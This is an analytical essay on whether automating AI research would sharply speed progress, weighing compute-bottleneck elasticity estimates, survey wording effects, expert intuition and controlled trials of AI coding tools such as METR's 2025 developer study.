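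Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If labour and chips have equal weight, that limits the speedup to between 5 and 6, and the full range of economic estimates that Forethought considers gives ceilings from 2 to about 100. Davidson expects the ceiling for AI research to be higher than most of these. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. But Davidson's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible comes from thinking the question through and talking to AI researchers, so it isn't an independent check on what researchers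 say.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for AI research itself. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of staff, average wages, the price of computing power and how much of it was used for research. They checked how far the ratio of computing power to staff had risen as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

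They analysed the data in two ways. The first treats computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could replace chips very easily. The second treats near-frontier experiments as the input, by also accounting for the computing power each company used for training, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

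The results differ because computing power got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times larger. An experiment at 1% of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much as before. Meanwhile, companies have spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. If computing power is the input they need, they bought much more of it as its price fell, which is consistent with it being a good substitute for labour. If they need near-frontier experiments, they kept paying for them as the price rose, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

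The next table shows what these values would mean if research labour grew 900-fold while the supply of the other input stayed fixed. It gives labour and the other input equal weight, as Forethought also assumes. The last column instead uses the 164-fold increase left after the square-root penalty.

| Source of the elasticity | σ | Speedup from 900 times the labour | Speedup after the penalty for parallel work |
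|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, computing power as input | 2.58 | 300 | 57 |
| Cobb–Douglas function | 1 | 30 | 13 |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments as input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forethought's own calculation with a Cobb–Douglas function gives 15, because it uses a slightly milder penalty for parallel work.

The range between the two estimates includes every answer in the Forethought interviews and extends far beyond them in both directions. Allowing for statistical error narrows the gap between the estimates only a little. Whitfill and Wu also calculate wider standard errors that include their uncertainty about the data. Within two of these standard errors, the speedup before the penalty is between 90 and 360 for the first analysis and up to about 5 for the second. A true zero is also hard to reconcile with the speedup that AI labour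 already seems to have brought at Anthropic.

The weakest figures are those for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing power as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training computing power on both sides of the second regression, so the fact that it explains 98% of the variation is no reason to prefer it. If the first analysis were correct, taking account of training computing power should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed the estimate completely.

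The results are also uncertain because the staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites. Companies may also decide how many people to hire and how many chips to buy for reasons that affect prices too. In every variation Whitfill and Wu tried, the first analysis pointed to substitutes and the second to complements, so which of the two inputs is used matters more than the details of the data.

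### Better data

Work from 2026 has not settled whether computing power limits the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and says it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month later, cites Whitfill and Wu to note that the bottleneck could be severe, but leaves it out of its own model.

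*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a Cobb–Douglas function with about two thirds of the weight on computing power. Under this function, 900 times the labour would speed up research about tenfold, or 5.5-fold after the penalty for parallel work. But a Cobb–Douglas function fixes σ at 1, so these estimates assume an answer to the question Whitfill and Wu were trying to settle.

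The most direct test would be an experiment inside an AI company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI for some of the labour could reduce the cost. The cheapest suggestion is another survey, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

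Asking managers about a doubling in team size would reveal very little about the ceiling, although they could answer from experience, which no one can do for 900 times the labour. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.38 if σ is about 0.7, a difference no manager could detect. With 900 times the labour, the same two values of σ give speedups of 30 and just under 5. An experiment would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to chips far more than a doubling does. At 30 times the labour, the speedups would be 5.5 and about 3.2, which a large enough trial might be able to distinguish.

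## How wording and lack of experience shape the answers

Until a company runs such an experiment, forecasters have to rely on what researchers tell them. The answers depend partly on how the question is worded and partly on whether the researchers have experienced a situation like the one it describes.

### Estimating the whole and estimating its parts

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the separate gains that Forethought's interviewees had estimated and got an average of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct answers. Two interviewees' figures help explain the difference.

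| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No bugs in experiments | 1.3 | 2 to 5 |
| Better experimental design | 1.15 | 2 to 4 |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 | 10 |
| Better division of chips and staff | 1.2 | 10 to 100 |
| All four multiplied | 1.9 | 400 to 20,000 |
| The same, if experiments take 30% of a project | 1.3 | 14 to 140 |
| The same, if experiments take 70% of a project | 1.6 | 31 to 330 |
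| Direct answer for a past project | 1.5 | 8 to 11, perhaps 35 to 120 |
| Direct answer for the overall pace | 1.5 to 3 | 20 |

The top three gains apply only to the experimental part of a project, while a better division of chips and staff speeds up all of it. The two corrected rows therefore apply Amdahl's law to the top three, using time shares from the imaginary ten-week project, where waiting for experiments takes 30% of the time, and coding and waiting together take 70%.

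For Researcher 3, the correction removes most of the discrepancy. If experiments take 30% of a project, the result is close to the range they gave for a real project. Nearly all of what remains comes from the better division of chips and staff, where the researcher said the range of possibilities was very wide. Almost any way of multiplying Researcher 1's figures gives a result that agrees with the direct answer for a past project.

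The gains can also overlap. Suppose half of a team's chip time goes to failed runs, and either careful debugging or better planning would prevent all the failures. Either one would double the useful chip time. Doing both would still only double it, but someone who multiplies the two estimates gets a factor of four.

Multiplied together, Researcher 5's gains come to less than the direct answers, probably because the list covers only ways to save computing power. It leaves out the most obvious effect of fast AI workers, that they write code and analyse results sooner.

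Kokotajlo and Lifland don't show how they arrived at 14, and they must have filled in some numbers themselves. Researcher 4, for example, said only that smaller experiments would "massively" speed things up. If they counted Researcher 3 as about 2,800, the middle of that person's range on a logarithmic scale, the other four researchers' products average about 3.7, close to the 3.5 average of their direct answers. The interviews are therefore poor evidence that researchers in general give inflated answers when they estimate the parts.

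Research on judgment gives some reason to expect that more detailed questions will inflate the estimates. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the first a higher probability. Psychologists call this unpacking. An interviewee who hears "no experiments ever have bugs" may remember weeks lost to bugs that they hadn't thought of when they estimated the overall pace.

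Tversky and Koehler studied probabilities, so it is a guess that unpacking affects estimates of speed. They found that spelling out the alternatives to a hypothesis makes it seem less likely, and Forethought's interviewees had listed the bottlenecks in their own past project before they estimated the pace of the field. Listing those bottlenecks could also have lowered the direct answers. A larger study could separate the two effects by giving a random half of the participants the list of gains before the overall question. Asking for counts might also help, because unpacking affects judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability. For example, an interviewer could ask how many of a team's last 20 experiments failed because of a bug.

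### Faster work and more valuable work

Questions about speed and questions about value also get different answers, even when they concern AI tools people use every day. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with unusual views about AI.

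METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. It asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

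The median speed gain was 3, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

A note by METR (2026) explains why speed gains can be so much larger. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day between writing documents and changing code. A document takes one hour and a code change takes five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer wants a balance of both, so METR measures the value of a day's work as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. By that measure, the best plan is to spend four hours on each kind of work, with or without AI.

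| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Time for the new day's work | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Value of the day's work | 1.8 | 4 |

The engineer does the old work 1.67 times as fast and the new work 3 times as fast, but a day's work becomes 2.24 times as valuable. Asking about speed on the new work overstates the gain because, without AI, the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes.

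The gap between speed and value can be much wider for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the working week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the overall speed gain is 3.9, though the website may hardly matter to the research. METR had expected such tasks to widen the gap more than they did.

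A progress multiplier is closer to a value gain, because it compares how much progress two companies make. Forethought's interviewers avoided part of this problem by asking how long a fixed amount of progress would take. But when they asked about a past project, the task was an old one, and a company with so much labour would probably choose different projects.

Respondents also gave noticeably different answers to two value questions that METR meant to be equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without it. METR also expected people to name more replacement workers than months, since several people have to divide the work and coordinate, but the answers didn't clearly show this. If respondents treated two colleagues as equivalent to twice the time, Forethought's interviewees may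 likewise have underestimated how hard it would be to coordinate 30 copies of everyone, although one did mention the burden of reviewing each other's code.

Many respondents struggled with simpler questions. About two thirds triggered at least one of METR's checks for inconsistent answers, most often because their reported shares of working time added up to 150% or more. METR removed only the ten worst cases from the original 359.

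METR's staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They knew about METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much time AI saves them, and METR leans towards thinking that knowing this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who gave a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this increased quantity more than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, but it checked only very high answers and might have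 found understatements among the low ones.

### Different wordings for different researchers

METR's respondents saw several versions of the question and could try to keep their answers consistent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It gave different versions to random groups of them, which makes the effect of the wording easier to see.

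One group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could outperform workers in this way in every occupation. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance of machines reaching this point for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job.

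Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the survey, that they don't know what explains the gap. The researchers who forecast the automation of occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some researchers may have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, despite instructions not to.

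Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. When they named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, the result was 17 years away, but when they gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away. In METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters gave the chance of a threefold acceleration before a fixed date, 2029. If the same effect applies there, their answers would have implied an earlier acceleration if they had named a year for a given probability.

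AI Impacts also had three versions of a question about an intelligence explosion.

| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster in under five years? | 299 | median "about even chance" |
| Once AI can do every task, will technological progress speed up dramatically, for example tenfold? | 298 | median 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
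| Once AI can do every task, will there be AI vastly better than people at all professions? | 282 | median 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

The top two questions are both about a tenfold speedup, but someone who cites only one could report either an even chance or a one-in-five chance, depending on which they choose. Part of the difference comes from the time limits, since more can happen in five years than in two. The top question also asks whether the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent could agree with the argument and still expect something to prevent the speedup. None of the versions gives a progress multiplier, because they concern technology in general or the abilities of AI.

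Another question in the survey bears more directly on the dispute over labour and chips. Researchers estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that halving the fall in the cost of computing had the largest estimated effect, while halving researcher effort had one of the smallest. Taken at face value, this supports people who expect little from extra labour. But surprisingly many respondents answered 0% or 100% for at least one input, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues suspect that these respondents misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% would mean, for example, that halving researcher effort would have prevented all progress.

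Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that when wording has a large effect on answers, this is evidence against the accuracy of any single answer. Their most extreme example comes from another study, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human survival. The estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible about their own field, but the example shows how much wording can matter when people have no sense of scale for what they are estimating.

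### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting experts' intuitions, including researchers' intuitions about their own work. The situation must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse, because burning buildings give warning signs and the commanders have seen many fires. By contrast, a study of long-term political forecasts found that experts did no better than people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein think that events on that scale are too complex to forecast.

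An expert's judgment may be reliable for one part of a job and not for another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on how long it takes to write code or run a familiar kind of experiment. They get much less on which of their ideas was worth the computing power, because they rarely see what would have happened if they had tried something else. They get none on how fast the whole field would move with 900 times the labour. Forethought's interviewees therefore had the best basis for answering questions about a past project and the weakest for questions about thirty years of progress.

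The researchers' confidence in their answers is not a good guide either. Kahneman and Klein say people can't tell by how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or a mental shortcut. They describe two shortcuts that could affect estimates of the speedup.

One possible bias is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just heard pulls their estimate towards it. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people who first consider $30,000. The expected difference is about $35,000, half the gap between the two numbers. Forethought's interviewees heard the number 30 several times, once for the copies and again for their speed. An interviewee with no figure in mind might have started from 30 and adjusted downwards. Anchoring could explain why all of their estimates of the overall pace are below 30, but so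 could a shortage of computing power. To test for anchoring, an interviewer would have to mention an unrelated number first and see whether the answers changed. Replacing 30 with 10 wouldn't be enough, because it would also change how much labour the imaginary company has.

The other shortcut is to answer an easier question. A researcher who can't work out how much faster the field would go may think instead of how much faster they could write code, which gives a high estimate, or of how long their last experiment spent waiting for chips, which gives a low one. This could explain part of the disagreement between interviewees who heard the same scenario, though the interviews don't show which of them took this shortcut.

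### What researchers have already experienced

Some parts of the scenario resemble things that researchers have been through.

| Part of the scenario | Closest experience | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer chips for each hour of work | Smaller budgets on some projects or at other employers | A thirtyfold cut, with time to adapt to it |
| Many more colleagues | Working at a fast-growing company | Thirty times the staff with no extra experiment compute |
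| Much faster colleagues | Coding agents that finish some tasks quickly | The same speed at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Many AI workers at once | Running several coding agents in parallel | Agents that need no human direction |

Changes in computing power are the most familiar of these. But when a company's budget grows, its models usually grow too and its staff learn new methods, so a researcher can't easily tell how much of the progress came from the added computing power. The Slack poll described earlier suggests that people also find it hard to reason about such changes, since the answers about a cut and an increase didn't fit a simple power law.

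Growing teams pose a similar problem. Someone whose team grew from 10 people to 40 has learned a lot about meetings and code review. But if the team also got four times as many chips, that person has not seen what the extra people would have achieved without the extra chips. New colleagues also bring different knowledge, which 30 copies of one person would not.

Forethought's interviewees had hardly any experience with AI agents, but by early 2026 METR's survey respondents had used coding agents for an average of seven months. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven technical staff cut their time on tasks by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Running several agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR treats these factors as a loose upper limit on the true gain,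 partly because people don't use the agent for everything.

Some company staff have seen larger changes. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code were a fair measure of coding labour, an eightfold increase would be just under a third of the way to 900 on a logarithmic scale. Staff who worked through that increase can describe which bottlenecks appeared first, which Forethought's interviewees had to imagine. But even these staff have little experience of AI that chooses research directions as well as they do.

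People need feedback as well as experience to judge a speedup accurately. A researcher who finishes a project with AI never sees how long the same project would have taken without it, so they can keep misjudging the speedup without noticing. In METR's survey, people who used AI more and had used it for longer reported larger value gains. They may have learned to use it well, or they may have used it more because they already believed in the gains.

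Comparing against unaided work is also getting harder. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of open-source developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. As researchers get used to agents, they learn more about automated research but may lose their sense of how long the work would take by hand, which they also need to estimate a progress multiplier.

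### What structured methods could repair

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one method for making expert judgments more reliable, which starts by testing the experts. They answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a 90% range. If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the true value. The organiser gives more weight to experts who do well on this test and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

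AI companies could write suitable test questions from their own records. One might ask how much longer a project took after its team lost half its chips, and another how many of last month's training runs failed because of bugs. The scores would show which researchers understand today's bottlenecks and which ones give ranges that are too narrow. They could also change the combined estimate of the speedup for the first three years' worth of progress, which would be close to 1.5 if Researcher 1 scored best and close to 20 if Researcher 3 did.

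But someone who scores well on questions about today's research may still misjudge a company with 900 times the labour. Knowing how a team copes with half its chips only partly helps predict how thousands of fast AI workers would cope with a thirtieth. The test would be more useful if companies added questions about larger changes as they happen, such as what a team will achieve next quarter with ten times as many agents.

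The Delphi method structures the discussion among participants, who answer anonymously with reasons, read a summary of the others' responses, and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Forethought's interviews included this kind of feedback only informally, with at least one interviewee learning that others expected computing power to be a bottleneck.

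Delphi rounds could clear up many of the misunderstandings described so far. Participants would probably notice that one person meant the speed of software progress and another the speed of AI progress overall, or that two listed gains save the same chip time. They could also point out considerations that others had missed. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, remembered only after making their estimate that AI doesn't need to sleep. The answers from before the discussion would still be worth recording, because people can converge by deferring to the group. If everyone hears the same plausible argument about computing power, they may become more confident without having learned anything new about how an automated company would work. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy evidence tends to make people overconfident when it is also repetitive.

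For future surveys, METR suggests asking managers and people who study productivity, who may have a better basis for comparison than someone judging only their own work. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some people for a month, which would give respondents a reason to think harder about their answers.

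It also wants to survey the same people again. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. A repeat survey next spring could show whether respondents report the gain they predicted, but not whether the gain is real, because both figures would come from their impressions of their own work.

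## Controlled trials and the gap between perceived and measured speed

Everyone who answered METR's survey had to guess how their work would have gone without AI. A randomised trial can measure this by assigning tasks at random to be done with or without AI. In some trials, participants also estimate how much AI changed their speed, and comparing their estimates with the measured change shows how accurate such guesses are.

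### METR's trial in early 2025

In the best-known trial, AI slowed developers down while they believed it was speeding them up. The trial, run by METR and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had 16 developers complete 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. At least 40 of the tasks were on machine learning software, such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's transformers library.

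Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split larger jobs into pieces of about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. If so, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or more small changes.

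METR estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast is a proxy for difficulty, and e^β − 1 is the change in time due to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

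| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64 |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The machine learning experts included staff at leading AI companies. They had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy, but their forecasts were further off than the developers'.

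Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. Its code was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

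The fifth reason is the developers' optimism. They were free to work without AI, so they could have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

The developers knew how long they had spent on each task. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own time records. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. At the average slowdown, a task that takes two hours without AI takes about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe that the same task would have taken almost three hours without AI.

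But the developers could tell which tasks suited AI better. The slowdown shrank steadily as the speedup they expected grew, and it disappeared on tasks they expected AI to shorten by at least a third.

The trial had only 16 participants, so the details of its result are fragile. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. A second developer later said they had misreported their experience and also belonged in that group. Including that person's tasks reduced the group's estimated gain from roughly 25% to about zero. The main result held up under several other analyses, but Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code.

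### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects.

Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The returning developers' result corresponds to working 1.22 times as fast with AI, compared with 0.84 times for all 16 developers in the first trial. That would be a large improvement in less than a year, but the two trials' intervals overlap, and the later figure excludes six of the original developers.

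In February 2026, METR reported that it no longer trusted this design. Some developers had refused to give up AI for half of their tasks, and METR had probably added to the refusals by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

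A trial can greatly understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a speedup of about 3. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the measured speedup is 1.11.

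METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low but cannot tell by how much. It also notes that only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing, which limits the bias. A re-analysis from March 2026, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. This raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%, under assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups.

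The missing tasks may matter less for the value of the work, since some are probably "Cadillac tasks" that nobody would do by hand. The refusals also don't prove a speedup. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, so people can be attached to a tool for reasons other than speed.

The trial also had problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If they counted the agent's running time as their own, the trial would understate the speedup. Some also said that the quality of their work depended on whether they used AI.

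METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

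### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found that AI makes people faster, usually on small, self-contained tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues report a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, from May and June 2022. They recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for finishing sooner. In each group, 35 people finished the task and a survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

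These programmers underestimated the gain. On average, the people who had used Copilot for an hour or so thought it had raised their productivity by 35%. People in the other group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average when asked how much it would have helped, so using the tool had not made the estimates more accurate.

Trials inside companies have found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial at Google, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a larger trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. AI raised their productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's first trial. But the larger trial measured output by counting proposed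 code changes, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise such counts without more work getting done, for example by splitting work into smaller pieces.

The trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to AI research. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on ten papers, five with Codex running GPT-5.4 and five without generative AI. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the Codex sessions did.

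In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it. A researcher could have spent much of that time on something else, so AI may have saved more human effort than time. But the five participants also co-wrote the study and knew when they were using AI. They chose only papers whose code would run in under 45 minutes, and they had no independent way to check whether a reproduction was correct. Reproducing a published result also leaves out one of the hardest parts of research, deciding which experiment is worth running.

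Evidence on less structured research is even more limited. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) observed twelve applied AI researchers in a 100-minute session, but it had no comparison group working without AI, so it could not estimate a speedup.

Gains on a first task may also come with drawbacks later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly gave 54 computer science students either a coding agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic code snippets. The students had to build a small web game and then extend it with only the chatbot's help. Those with the agent finished the first version faster and more accurately, but they understood their code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they extended it. One of Owen's interviewees had the same worry about research code.

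*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found that positive effects on productivity were more pronounced in perceived results than in objective or statistically tested ones. The studies also differ in their tasks and measures, so this difference does not show that people overestimate their own gains.

### From a single task to a whole laboratory

METR's finding that an early-2025 AI tool slowed expert developers down does not refute a high progress multiplier. The developers lost time checking and repairing the work of an unreliable assistant that did not know their projects. A superhuman coder is by definition as good as the company's best coder, so it would not need a person to clean up its code. Forethought's scenario goes further and also automates assigning and checking the work. The slowdown is therefore very weak evidence about how fast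 a company in either scenario would go.

The trials with large gains are equally weak evidence for a high multiplier. In the imaginary ten-week project, coding takes four weeks. If AI sped up all the coding by a factor of 2.26, as Copilot did for writing a web server, the whole project would go only 1.29 times as fast. If AI made all the coding take 19% longer, the project would take 10.8 weeks. No trial measured what happens when a whole company speeds up and its teams compete for the same chips, or when AI chooses the experiments.

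The early-2025 result is more relevant to forecasts of when AI will reach these milestones. The models in the trial did well on coding benchmarks, and machine learning experts expected them to save a lot of time on real work, but they didn't. Forecasts of a superhuman coder based on benchmark scores could be too early for the same reason.

### Why the misperception does not give a discount

A reader might still use METR's first trial to correct researchers' estimates. The developers in that trial believed AI cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it actually increased the time by 19%. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.49. Dividing by that factor would reduce a speedup of 5, roughly the average of the direct answers in Forethought's interviews, to 3.4.

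The result depends heavily on which trial, which group and which method the reader picks.

| Basis for the correction | Calculation | A speedup of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, developers' estimates afterwards | divide by 1.49 | 3.4 |
| The same, using the ends of the measured interval | divide by 1.28 to 1.74 | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| The same, in percentage points | 80% less time becomes 41% less | 1.7 |
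| Becker and colleagues, machine learning experts' forecasts | divide by 1.92 | 2.6 |
| Peng and colleagues, participants' estimates | multiply by 1.47 to 1.67 | 7.3 to 8.4 |

The last row gives a range because "35%" could mean 35% less time or 35% more work in the same time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also contrasts the two trials, since developers overestimated the gain in one and underestimated it in the other. If a reader corrected for the Copilot result in percentage points, the task's completion time would be negative.

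Dividing by a fixed factor also gives strange results for low estimates. Researcher 1 in Forethought's interviews thought the first three years' worth of progress would go 1.5 times as fast. The correction reduces this to 1.0, which would mean that 900 times the labour adds nothing, and it would turn any lower estimate into a slowdown.

The developers in the trial could easily have missed a loss of 23 minutes on a two-hour task, because tasks vary in length by much more than that. They would have been more likely to notice a fivefold speedup, which would cut a two-hour task to 24 minutes. METR's doubts about the tenfold gains reported in its 2026 survey suggest that claims of large speedups can also be wrong. But the trial found no average speedup near fivefold, so it can't show whether the developers' error would grow or shrink at that size.

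Forethought's interviewees also made a different kind of judgment from the developers in METR's trial. The developers had done the work and misjudged how long it would have taken by hand. The interviewees knew what research was like with little help from AI and had to imagine an automated company. They could misjudge the supply of chips, the value of smaller experiments or the difficulty of coordinating thousands of AI copies, errors that played no part in METR's trial. Their estimates could be wrong by far more than a factor of 1.5, in either direction.

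The trials justify wider ranges around self-reports. A group that says AI makes it 1.25 times as fast may actually be working more slowly than before. Judging by the errors in METR's and Peng's trials, a fivefold speedup reported from experience could reasonably be anywhere from about threefold to eightfold. An imagined speedup deserves a wider range. This adds little to the uncertainty in the interviews, because the five researchers' estimates already differed by more than a factor of ten.

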